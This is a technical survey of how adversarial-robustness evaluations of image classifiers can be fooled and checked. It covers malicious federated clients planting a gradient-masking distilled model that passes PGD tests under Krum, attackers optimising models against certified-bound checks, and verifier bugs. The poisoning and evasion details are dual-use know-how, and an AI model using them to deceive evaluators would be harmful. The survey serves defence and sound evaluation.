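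Krum adds up the squared changes over all weights, so an attacker who changes only a few weights can change each one a lot. For example, moving a million weights by 0.001 each gives a squared distance of 1, and so does moving 1,000 weights by about 0.03 each. Changing one layer can be enough to inflate the logits. In the many networks that use ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, multiplying any one layer's weights and biases by ten makes the logits roughly ten times larger.

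Once Krum picks a malicious update, the distilled model replaces the old one completely, and the honest clients start the next round from it. They may be unable to repair it because they use PGD to create their training images, and where PGD stalls, those images have only a little random noise added. Zizzo and colleagues did not test this, but it would help explain why the planted weakness lasted. They report that the attack's effect settled after 15 rounds on MNIST and 100 on Fashion-MNIST.

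### Why Trimmed Mean and Bulyan resisted

Trimmed Mean treats each weight separately. In the version that Zizzo and colleagues used, the server finds the median of the clients' values for a weight and then averages the $n-2f$ values closest to it. With 51 clients, 24 of them attackers, the server averages three values. In Bulyan, the server first applies Krum repeatedly to collect $n-2f$ updates and then runs a trimmed mean on those. Bulyan tolerates fewer attackers, at most 12 out of 51 clients.

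The distillation attack failed against both rules. Zizzo and colleagues explain that it needs fine control over the weights, which the attackers lose when the server averages around the median. They give no figures for these failed attempts.

Their explanation is plausible, though it depends on how large the malicious changes are. If 24 attackers send the same value for a weight and at least two honest values lie on each side of it, the median and the two other values that the server averages with it all equal the attackers' value, so Trimmed Mean adopts it exactly. Trimmed Mean blocks only values at or beyond the edge of the honest range. The distillation attack probably produces many of those, because it packs large changes into one small layer. Attackers who spread the same changes over many rounds might do better, but Zizzo and colleagues don't report trying this.

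The attackers still damaged both Trimmed Mean and Bulyan with a known convergence attack, which keeps malicious updates within the ordinary variation between clients. For Trimmed Mean, they sent values 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and accuracy under PGD on MNIST fell from 92.82% to a peak of 46.20%, after which it dropped quickly. For Bulyan, they stayed within one standard deviation, and accuracy fell from 92.71% to 79.01%, though Bulyan faced only half as many attackers. An organiser who runs PGD can detect losses like these and tell that training has gone wrong.

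### What the planted model scored

With Krum, the organiser would have seen almost nothing wrong in the PGD scores. The server used Krum for every result in the following table, and the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST.

| Accuracy on | MNIST, no attackers | MNIST, planted model | Fashion-MNIST, no attackers | Fashion-MNIST, planted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
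| Unaltered images | 97.41% | 88.42% | 85.49% | 77.33% |
| PGD | 81.82% | 81.99% | 70.02% | 67.41% |
| Transfer attack | not reported | 12.64% | not reported | 33.74% |
| Logit-scaled attack | not reported | 0.29% | not reported | 4.19% |

On MNIST, the planted model's PGD accuracy was within 0.2 points of what Krum achieved with only honest clients. Scaling the logits before taking the gradient showed that the planted model had practically no robustness. The transfer attack, which doesn't use the planted model's gradients, exposed the problem less fully. A tester who relied on it alone would have overestimated the Fashion-MNIST model's robustness by at least 29 points.

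Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 9 points on MNIST and 8 on Fashion-MNIST, which was a warning sign. But an organiser would need an honest run for comparison to notice it, and a real system may not have one. Krum also lowers accuracy when every client is honest, because it discards the work of 50 clients out of 51. On MNIST it reduced PGD accuracy to 81.82%, from 90.92% with plain averaging, so an organiser used to such losses might have blamed Krum for the drop on unaltered images too.

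The small gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD is a weaker clue. PGD lowered the planted MNIST model's accuracy by only 6.4 points, compared with 15.6 for the honest Krum model. But it lowered the accuracy of the honest model trained with plain averaging by only 8.2 points, so a small drop is not suspicious in itself.

### How far the evidence goes

Zizzo and colleagues tested the attack only on two simple data sets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, because federated adversarial training requires so much computation. They also used the largest number of attackers that Krum is meant to withstand, 24 out of 51, and reported no runs with fewer. If the attackers did work together, the calculation above suggests that having so many helped them a great deal.

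Few real attackers could control 47% of the clients in a large system. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) object even to the 10 to 25% that many poisoning studies assume, which could mean more than ten million users in an app like Google's keyboard. But Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* that large systems select only a few clients in each round, so malicious clients can outnumber honest ones in some rounds by chance.

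Of the two headline figures, 81.99% is the PGD accuracy in the round where it peaked, while 0.29% is an average over the rounds after the attack had settled. If Krum picked an honest update in the peak round, the 81.99% would be at least partly real. This is unlikely, because accuracy on unaltered images was only 88.42% in that round, while honest training with Krum reached 97.41%. Still, it would have been better to run both attacks on the same saved model.

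Zizzo and colleagues also report no logit-scaled attack on the models they trained without attackers, so the 81.82% for honest Krum training is only an apparent figure. Without that control, one can't strictly tell how much of the collapse to 0.29% comes from the distillation. It would be very surprising if much of it had another cause, since rescaling the logits lowered measured robustness by only a few points for most of the models that Yu and colleagues tested.

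The same paper contains an inflated PGD score that no attacker caused. On FE-MNIST, a data set of handwritten characters in 62 classes divided among 3,500 users, the best federated model scored 33.69% under PGD with up to 40 steps. More steps and restarts cut accuracy on this data set by 10 to 20%. If Zizzo and colleagues mean percentage points, the model's true accuracy under attack was between about 14% and 24%, or lower.

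### A mistaken evaluator and a deceived one

Papernot and colleagues were mistaken about defensive distillation, but they knew what they had built and published the procedure, including the temperature, so Carlini and Wagner could work out why the attack had failed. The organiser in the Krum experiment has been deceived about how the model was made. They believe it comes from PGD training, and PGD scores for such models are usually only a few points too high. If they follow the standard advice and adapt the attack to the defence, they will design it for PGD training, which is not the defence the model uses.

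In 2021, Zizzo and colleagues set out the attacker's aims, which include high accuracy under the standard PGD attack, up to the largest budget that the defender will check. Because the attacker designs the model to pass this test, a pass is much weaker evidence of robustness than it would be for a model that nobody had tampered with.

When an evaluator has simply made a mistake, a second attack that works differently has a good chance of revealing it, because nobody designed the model to withstand that attack. This would have worked on the planted model too, since the organiser could have divided the logits as a routine check without suspecting distillation. But an attacker who expects that check can look for another way to hide the weakness. The organiser therefore needs tests whose results hold however the model was trained, or at least some tests that the clients can't predict.

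The server sends every client the full model, so any client can exploit the weakness with a white-box attack, including clients that had no part in planting it.

### What federated studies tested in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack has become the standard benchmark in robustness research, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a comparison of training methods. Some federated papers also use it, such as *FedProphet* (2024), which presents a method for clients with little memory and reports accuracy under both 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. Several later federated papers rely on PGD or weaker tests.

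*QFAL* (2025), which applies federated adversarial training to quantum models, measures robustness with PGD. *FedAPT* (2025), a method for models that combine images and text, reports its main results against 100-step PGD. More steps help an attack that is making slow progress, but not one whose gradient is zero. *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain-computer interfaces, has its clients train against single-step FGSM to save computation. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues showed that such models need to be tested with a stronger attack than FGSM.

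Using several attacks doesn't help if nobody questions odd results. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) used four attacks to test a CIFAR-10 model trained across ten clients in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*. The model classified 66.23% of unaltered images correctly and 51.51% under FGSM, but 77% under seven-step PGD and 76% under each of the other two attacks. One of these was Carlini and Wagner's, which large logits should not stall, though Dang and colleagues ran it for only ten steps.

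A score of 77% can't be the model's true robustness. An attacker is always allowed to leave an image unaltered, so true robustness can't exceed accuracy on unaltered images. Either the attacks failed badly or the figures come from different sets of images. Dang and colleagues present the PGD result as an improvement of 5 points over centralised training. The random noise they add to the test images to disrupt the attacker's changes may be part of the problem. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel.

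The same anomaly appears in *Lorica* (2025), by Qi, Xue and colleagues, a method that gives each client its own robust model. One baseline, ordinary PGD training with averaging, scored 12.45% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images and 25.27% under PGD. *Lorica*'s own figures look more reasonable, at 60.83% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 57.52% under PGD. But its accuracy fell to 54.26% under FGSM, a single-step attack that should not normally do more damage than PGD, which takes many steps.

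Xiong and colleagues used only four transfer attacks, all crafted on a client's own model. With the data split evenly, one of their CIFAR-10 networks kept between 79.87% and 85.39% accuracy. This test fits their threat model, in which the attacker is a client who doesn't have the victim's exact weights, but it gives little idea of what would happen if the attacker did have them. The planted Fashion-MNIST model, after all, kept 33.74% accuracy under a transfer attack and 4.19% under logit scaling.

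Qi and colleagues write that most methods for federated adversarial training assume honest participants. They instead make 5 to 15% of the clients malicious. These clients flip labels or send corrupted updates to make the model worse. Neither attack tests whether a client could make the model look more robust than it is.

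## Checking the distilled model with certified bounds

In 2021, Zizzo and colleagues proposed a check that works however the clients trained the model. The server still runs PGD, but it also computes provable bounds on the logits for every change an attacker may make to an image. Computing these bounds doesn't involve following gradients, so large logits can't stall it. At small radii, the check exposed the distilled model immediately. At the radius used for training, it couldn't prove anything even about an honestly trained model, so the server had to rely on a cruder signal.

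### How zonotopes bound a network's output

The method, abstract interpretation, runs a calculation on a whole set of inputs at once. It starts with the set of all images within a given radius of the original and works out, layer by layer, a set that contains every output they can produce. If the correct class has the highest logit everywhere in the final set, no allowed change can make the model misclassify the image. The method never certifies an image that isn't robust, but it can fail to certify one that is, because the final set usually also contains outputs that the network can't produce.

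The simplest such set gives each value an upper and a lower limit. A zonotope also records how the values depend on each other. It writes each value as

$$\hat{x} = \eta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta_i e_i, \qquad -1 \le e_i \le 1,$$

where $\eta_0$ is the centre and the error terms $e_i$ can vary freely between −1 and 1. Two values that share an error term move together.

Zizzo and colleagues illustrate this with a single layer that has two inputs, each between 0 and 0.5. As zonotopes, the inputs are $x_1 = 0.25 + 0.25e_1$ and $x_2 = 0.25 + 0.25e_2$. The layer's weights are (2, 1) and (1, −1), so its outputs are

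$$x_3 = 2x_1 + x_2 = 0.75 + 0.5e_1 + 0.25e_2,$$
$$x_4 = x_1 - x_2 = 0.25e_1 - 0.25e_2.$$

The first output lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second between −0.5 and 0.5. Plain intervals give the same limits, but they also allow impossible combinations, such as $x_3 = 0$ with $x_4 = 0.5$. The zonotope is a parallelogram with half the area of the rectangle that the intervals describe.

The difference matters when the server compares two logits. Suppose the correct class has logit $x_3 + 0.1$ and a wrong class has logit $x_4$. With intervals, the correct class could trail by 0.4, so the server can't certify the image. With zonotopes, the correct class leads by $0.85 + 0.25e_1 + 0.5e_2$, which is always at least 0.1, so the server can certify the image.

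The bounds lose precision at the ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. A ReLU leaves $x_3$ unchanged because $x_3$ is never negative, but $x_4$ can have either sign, and no zonotope can represent the bend at zero exactly. DeepZono, the method behind these bounds, replaces the bend with a sloping band and adds an error term for the band's width. For $x_4$ the result is $0.125 + 0.125e_1 - 0.125e_2 + 0.125e_3$, which can fall to −0.25 although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Every unit whose input can have either sign adds error of this kind, and later layers can amplify it. A larger radius increases the number of such units, so the bounds quickly become loose.

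### The 2021 experiment

The experiment had 500 clients, 175 of them (35%) malicious, and the server drew five at random for each round. It combined their updates with a median-based rule that tolerates two attackers out of five, but a random draw contains three or more about 23% of the time. The attackers waited until the model had nearly converged and they held a majority of the draw, then replaced the model.

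They tried two replacements. One was a distilled model like the one planted in 2020, trained at a temperature of 100 on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10. The other had a backdoor, meaning that a fixed pattern, here faint vertical stripes, makes the model choose the attacker's class. The pattern changed pixels by 0.1 on MNIST and 6/255 on CIFAR-10, less than the changes the model was supposed to resist.

The server kept some images that no client trained on. It ran certification on 1,000 of them for MNIST but only 100 for CIFAR-10, where each image takes longer, and used another 5,000 for the other tests. It accepted a new model only if accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy under PGD and certified accuracy were each at least 90% of their values in the previous round, and the certifiable loss changed by at most 10%.

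In the table, the small radius is 0.1 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. The training radius, which the PGD attack also used, is 0.25 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Model | Unaltered images | PGD | Certified, small radius | Loss, small radius | Certified, training radius | Loss, training radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, honest | 98.78% | 92.03% | 91.4% | 0.15 | 0% | 33 |
| MNIST, distilled | 97.23% | 95.22% | 0% | 8,500 | 0% | 44,000 |
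| MNIST, backdoored | 98.81% | 94.10% | 0% | 51 | 0% | 202 |
| CIFAR-10, honest | 72.71% | 40.24% | 60% | 0.13 | 0% | 5,400 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 78.35% | 44.17% | 0% | 2.1 million | 0% | 370 million |
| CIFAR-10, backdoored | 74.70% | 32.47% | 41% | 1.14 | 0% | 15,000 |

On CIFAR-10, the distilled model beat the honest one in both of the first two columns, so an organiser who saw only those columns would have preferred it. On MNIST, it also scored higher under PGD and lost only 1.6 points on unaltered images, whereas the model planted in 2020 lost 9.

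At the small radius, certified accuracy is 91.4% for the honest model and 0% for the distilled model. The honest model is therefore proven to classify 91.4% of the images correctly under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. The distilled model's score doesn't prove that it is weak, because the bounds may be too loose. The server can still use the score as a check without resolving this, because an honest model can reach 91.4% and the distilled one doesn't.

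The check also detects the MNIST backdoor. Dividing the logits probably wouldn't, because the backdoor doesn't depend on large logits. The stripes change pixels by 0.1, so a correct method cannot certify any image on which they work at a radius of 0.1. But on CIFAR-10 the stripes are six times as large as the small radius, and the server could still certify 41% of the images. The server would have rejected that model anyway, because its PGD accuracy was only about 81% of the honest model's.

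### A loss that depends on the size of the logits

At the training radius, certified accuracy is useless because the honest model also scores 0%. On MNIST it had already fallen to 33.4% at a radius of 0.15. True robustness at 0.25 could therefore be anywhere between 0 and 92.03%, as far as these two tests can tell. Zizzo and colleagues turn instead to the certifiable loss,

$$L(z,y) = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{q \neq y}(z_q - z_y)\Big),$$

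where the server takes the largest value of $z_q - z_y$ that the bounds allow. The loss is the furthest that any wrong class could get ahead of the correct one. It is zero for a certified image, and for other images it grows both with real weakness and with slack in the bounds. A high loss is therefore a warning and proves nothing about the model.

The loss also grows with the logits. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes every bound and the loss ten times larger. Certified accuracy stays the same, since it depends only on whether the bounds guarantee that the correct class has the highest logit. Distillation enlarges the logits by design, so some of the difference in loss is unrelated to robustness.

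On MNIST at the training radius, the distilled model's loss is about 1,300 times the honest model's. Training at a temperature of 100 should enlarge the logits by at most about 100 times, and Carlini and Wagner measured 83, which leaves a factor of 13 or more that larger logits don't explain. On CIFAR-10 the loss is about 69,000 times higher, and the temperature of 25 leaves a factor of about 2,700. The remainder probably reflects the lack of adversarial training, because ordinary networks amplify small changes far more than PGD-trained ones. This rough estimate assumes that the honest model's logits are about as large as an ordinary network's. PGD-trained models tend to be less confident, so scale may account for more of the difference. Zizzo and colleagues don't report the sizes of the logits, but they could have removed most of the effect of scale by dividing the loss by the typical gap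 between the top two logits on unaltered images.

An attacker can also easily exploit the dependence on scale. At the training radius, the backdoored MNIST model had a loss of 202, against 33 for the honest model. Dividing the backdoored model's last layer by about six would make the two losses equal without changing any decisions. Rescaling wouldn't work for a distilled model, which needs its large logits to stall PGD. The server would still catch the rescaled backdoor at a radius of 0.1, where its certified accuracy would remain at 0% and its loss would be about 8, against 0.15 for the honest model. The server should therefore check several radii.

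Another gap is that the server compares each model only with the previous one. The 10% limit therefore works only if attackers can't work together to change the model slowly over many rounds. If they could, and honest rounds in between didn't undo their work, they would need 76 rounds to raise the MNIST loss from 33 to 44,000.

### An attacker who optimises against the check

Zizzo and colleagues then attacked their own defence and gave the attacker the images that the server certifies. An attacker can't fake the bounds on a given image, but DeepZono can take a few seconds on complex images, so the server checks only a sample. The attacker therefore tries to build a model that gives the right figures on the sample and is weak on all other images.

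The attacker first distilled a model and then trained it further to match the server's certification figures. Training for those figures alone removed the effect of distillation, so the attacker had to distil the model and match the figures at the same time. Two other approaches failed. When the attacker started from a backdoored model, the further training destroyed the backdoor and left a robust model. When the attacker used PGD training on the checked images instead, certified accuracy and loss on those images stayed poor.

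The attack partly worked against a server that checked only certified accuracy at 0.1. The model passed every test, including PGD at 0.25, but an attacker who divided the logits by 100 could still easily fool it at 0.25. At a budget of 0.1, the model became more robust as the attacker matched more of the checked images, and the improvement carried over to the test set. The server's check in effect forced the attacker to make the model robust up to the checked radius, but not beyond it.

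The attack was much harder when the server also tracked the loss at 0.25. The attacker couldn't match the loss at that radius directly, and had to start at 0.1 and raise the radius in steps of 0.01. With 500 checked images, the attack had found no solution after 72 hours. Here too, the model's true robustness rose as the attacker matched more images. On CIFAR-10, the attack produced no working model. Zizzo and colleagues suspect that the network was too small to satisfy two conflicting goals, and say a larger one might succeed.

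The 72-hour failure is weak evidence, because only one attack failed and a better optimiser or more computing time might succeed. The growth in real robustness is more encouraging, because an attacker who gets further also gains less, but this result also comes from one attack method on one small network. The server could make the task harder by choosing different images each round, so that the attacker couldn't prepare for them.

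### What verifiers can prove in 2025 and 2026

A method like DeepZono is an incomplete verifier, because it may give no answer about a robust image. A complete verifier continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample. Most do this by branch and bound, which splits a ReLU unit whose input can have either sign into two cases, one for each sign. The unit is linear within each case, so its slack disappears. But each split can double the number of cases, so 50 such units could produce about 10¹⁵ cases.

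This is why truly robust models remain hard to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that, despite steady progress, verifiers still can't certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time. Useful certificates come mainly from networks trained for the purpose, with the bounds included in the training loss. Surprisingly, the loosest bounds, plain intervals, work best for this. One explanation, cited in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), is that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to optimise.

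Both papers use distillation from a PGD-trained teacher to improve certified accuracy, so distillation is not a problem in itself. Melis and colleagues keep the temperature at 1, so the training doesn't inflate the logits as defensive distillation does. The student also trains on interval bounds, which makes it easier to verify.

The best current figures come from an annual contest between verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One benchmark uses networks produced by state-of-the-art certified training. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network.

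| Data set and radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The verifier settled nearly every image, so true robustness at 8/255 lies between 35.49% and 36.83%, if its proofs are correct. But the model classifies only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 72.71% for the honest CIFAR-10 model of 2021. The older PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius, but that figure is only an upper bound on its true robustness.

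Computing time is the other limit. Across six such networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, using about 35 days of computing on their own. A server that has to decide after every round can't wait that long, but it can still use fast approximate bounds. Zonotopes remain competitive for this. PyRAT and CORA, which both rely on them, came third and sixth among the 13 tools in 2026.

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for it, but some allowed changes to only a single pixel. On two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, where every pixel could change by up to 1/255, it proved 123 of 200 properties within the 100-second limit for each.

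### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all, and returns the most common class. If that class wins with a probability of at least $p$, no change with an ℓ2 size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where σ is the amount of noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. The method uses only the model's decisions, so large logits don't affect it.

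The certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the network on its own, and it has a small chance of being wrong because $p$ is estimated from a sample. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and allows an error rate of 0.1%. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius at σ = 0.25 is only about 0.8.

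The method works on large images, and *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5. But these radii cover only small changes when an attacker can alter every pixel value. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of 1.74. If every value can change, a radius of 0.75 guarantees protection only up to about 3.5/255 per value.

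A certificate can also come from a Lipschitz bound, which limits how strongly a network amplifies changes in its input. The bound has to hold for every input the certificate covers. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove such a guarantee in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, but they enforce the limit only at randomly sampled points, so they describe their measured robustness as empirical rather than certified.

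### Bugs in the verifiers

A bug in a verifier can make it certify an image that an attacker can break. Such errors are hard to notice because the obvious way to refute false proofs is to find counterexamples, and attacks often miss them. In 2023, a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for every property in the contest's vision transformer benchmark. The organisers later found that these results were unsound.

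Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to catch such errors. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify preselected inputs, and used ordinary adversarial training to make the networks resist attack elsewhere. Neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts had found any of the 206 counterexamples they kept. In the two networks they examined, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from inputs that the network classified correctly.

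Three well-known verifiers certified some of the inputs with planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a library that mishandled one kind of pooling layer, and the library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou falsely certified 90% of the planted cases on one vision transformer and 100% on another, and nobody has established exactly why.

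The contest has since adopted a version of this test. In the 2025 version, every instance had a counterexample, so a tool that claimed a proof probably had a bug, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). On the 2026 version, NeuralSAT received eight penalties for incorrect answers and α,β-CROWN received one. Across the main track, eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty. The penalties cover invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, and one tool received 955, largely because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples.

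The vision transformer benchmark still can't expose a false proof, because its designers removed nearly all the images with known adversarial examples. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's perfect score needs independent checking. It may use a better method, but on the CIFAR-100 networks it proved only 35 properties to α,β-CROWN's 127, and it received ten penalties elsewhere.

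Even a verifier without bugs may prove something slightly different from what the user needs. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, which can change the result when two logits are almost equal. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of having verifiers output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

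## Reweighted training and TRADES: overestimated robustness without an attacker

Proving robustness is still too slow for most networks, so researchers who propose a new training method usually support it with attack results. Some of these methods stall PGD much as the planted model in the Krum experiment did, although nobody designed them to. A researcher who tries many ideas and keeps those that raise PGD accuracy will keep some that only make PGD fail, because the score rises either way.

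### How GAIRAT weights its training images

Ordinary adversarial training gives every image the same weight. Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training (GAIRAT), which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, gives more weight to images that PGD breaks quickly. For each training image, it counts the PGD steps κ for which the model still gives the right answer. An image that fails after one step probably lies close to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, so it gets a large weight. An image that survives every step gets a small one. The training problem becomes

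$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega(\kappa_i)\, L(\theta, \tilde{x}_i, y_i),$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the altered image and the weights ω average 1. Early in training, when the boundary is still unreliable, every image has a weight of 1.

The step count measures distance well only if PGD works. If PGD stalls on an image, the image seems safe and gets less weight, so further training does little to correct the problem. Masking could sustain itself this way, though nobody seems to have tested whether this happens in GAIRAT.

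### Multiplying the logits by ten

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained a model with this method on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with two versions of PGD, using a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). PGD-20 takes 20 steps from one random start. PGD+ takes 40 steps from each of five starts and counts the attack as successful if the model misclassifies the image at any of the 200 steps. They then ran both attacks again with the logits multiplied by 10 before the softmax. For comparison, they included friendly adversarial training, which trains on images altered just enough to fool the model.

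| Training method | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Under standard PGD-20, GAIRAT looked 7 points more robust than standard adversarial training. Under the stronger attack for each model, it was about 3 points less robust. Running PGD for more steps would not have revealed this, because 200 very small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

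The unscaled figures come from the original papers, while the scaled attack on GAIRAT used the retrained network, so some of the 10-point drop could come from differences between the networks. But Hitaj and colleagues also ran both attacks themselves with factors from 0.01 to 100, and GAIRAT's accuracy was lowest at 10 under each. For the other two methods, accuracy was lowest at 1, the ordinary setting.

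GAIRAT did not collapse like the planted MNIST model. It still had 43.27% accuracy, though Hitaj and colleagues had not yet tried AutoAttack.

### Why the best scale differs between models

Hitaj and colleagues say that multiplying the logits restores a gradient that had vanished. Underflow can't be why it vanished, because larger logits make underflow worse. More likely, GAIRAT's logits are too close together.

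PGD needs only one wrong class to overtake the correct one, but the cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class in proportion to its probability. Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct class a logit of 0.5, the runner-up 0.4 and the other eight classes 0. The runner-up then has only 16% of the weight on wrong classes, so PGD mostly raises the eight classes that are further behind. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives the runner-up 87% of the weight, and PGD concentrates on the class that is easiest to reach.

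On a more confident model, the same factor causes rounding errors. A gap of 1.7 between the top two logits becomes 17, which is enough for the top probability to round to 1. This may be why the scaled attack did so badly against friendly adversarial training.

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, found clearer cases of logits that were too small. Among 19 CIFAR-10 models, two had logits close to zero and never gave any class a probability of 0.51 or more, while the others reached nearly 1. One of the two, a model by Jin and Rinard, kept 52.34% accuracy under an attack with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Rescaling the logits to a fixed range, with no other change, cut this to 18.29%. Changing the loss function and adding random noise to the model's outputs, so that the attack tried more wrong classes,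 brought it down to 7.54%.

Neural level sets, a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, has the opposite problem, with logit gaps in the thousands. Croce and Hein attacked it with 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With no division, almost every gradient entry was exactly zero and the model looked highly robust. Dividing the logits reduced the share of zeros, and the measured accuracy fell sharply.

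On the full test set, Croce and Hein ran PGD with three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and their own version, which adjusts the step size automatically. All seven runs left exactly 78.94% accuracy. When they replaced the cross-entropy loss with Carlini and Wagner's difference of logits, the same seven methods left between 40% and 42.3%. A tester who had varied only the step size might have taken the agreement between the first seven runs as confirmation of the 78.94% figure.

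This defence had a reported robust accuracy of 43.17% on CIFAR-10, so the original evaluation evidently had not relied on PGD with the ordinary loss. AutoAttack lowered that figure by only 3 points. The gap was larger on MNIST, where AutoAttack reduced the reported 97.35% to 90.85%.

A tester who doesn't know whether the logits are too large or too small should try scaling them by factors both above and below 1. The best factor can differ between images, so the tester should count an image as broken if the attack succeeds at any scale. Picking the single best factor for the whole test set, as Hitaj and colleagues did, can still overestimate robustness.

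Another option is a loss that doesn't depend on scale. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that one model's PGD accuracy changed markedly when its logits were multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. The paper's attack replaces the logits with the cosine of the angle between the image's features in the second-to-last layer and each class's weights. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so large logits can't saturate the softmax. But the cosines leave out the lengths of the weight vectors and the bias terms, which also affect the model's decision, so the attack follows the gradient of a slightly different classifier.

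### Choosing the scale at every step

Yu and Xu's 2023 method uses a gap of 1 between the top two logits, a value they had chosen by experiment. In 2025, Yu and colleagues tried to derive the best gap from the size of the rounding error. They bound the relative error in the most important part of the gradient by

$$\frac{u}{c\,(1-p_1)\,\lvert\nabla_x(z_2-z_1)\rvert},$$

where $u$ is the largest rounding error ($2^{-23}$ in 32-bit arithmetic), $c$ is the factor that multiplies the logits, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two largest logits before scaling, and $p_1$ is the highest probability after it. The slope $\nabla_x(z_2-z_1)$ doesn't depend on $c$, so the bound is lowest where $c(1-p_1)$ is highest. If $c$ is very small, so is the product. If $c$ is very large, $1-p_1$ vanishes faster than $c$ grows. The best value lies in between.

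With only two classes, one can work it out by hand. If $t$ is the gap after scaling, $c(1-p_1)$ is proportional to $t/(1+e^t)$, which peaks at a gap of about 1.28. With ten classes and all nine wrong ones tied, the peak is at about 2.1. The best gap thus depends on all the logits, which change as the attack proceeds. The new loss, T-MIFPE, recalculates it before every step:

$$L_{\text{T-MIFPE}}(z,y) = L\!\left(\frac{t^{*} z}{z_1-z_2},\, y\right),$$

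where $t^{*}$ is the best gap and the attack treats the scaling factor as a constant when it computes the gradient. Yu and colleagues derive separate rules for targeted attacks and for images that already fool the model.

The analysis treats $u$ as a fixed amount, although floating-point rounding errors usually shrink along with the numbers. It also concerns how accurately the computer calculates the gradient, but in the ten-class example above, even the exact gradient is a poor guide.

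The new loss improved very little on the 2023 method. On 15 CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.19 points more, and on two ImageNet models it did slightly worse. A fixed gap of 1 was probably already close enough to the optimum. Both methods are efficient compared with AutoAttack, though. On the most robust of the 15 models, the new loss reduced accuracy to 65.95% in 100 steps, while AutoAttack reduced it to 65.87% in at least 4,900.

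One of the 15 models still appeared much more robust than it was. It came from max-margin adversarial training, which is designed to move the decision boundary as far as possible from each image. The model's accuracy was 47.05% under PGD with the new loss but 39.76% under AutoAttack, so PGD must have had a problem on this model that rescaling doesn't fix.

### Imbalanced gradients

In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe a failure in which the gradient leads the attack in the wrong direction, even though it is neither zero nor badly rounded. An attacker can increase the margin loss $z_{\max} - z_y$, where $z_{\max}$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes and $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, by raising $z_{\max}$ or lowering $z_y$. When these require opposite changes to a pixel, PGD follows whichever term has the steeper slope.

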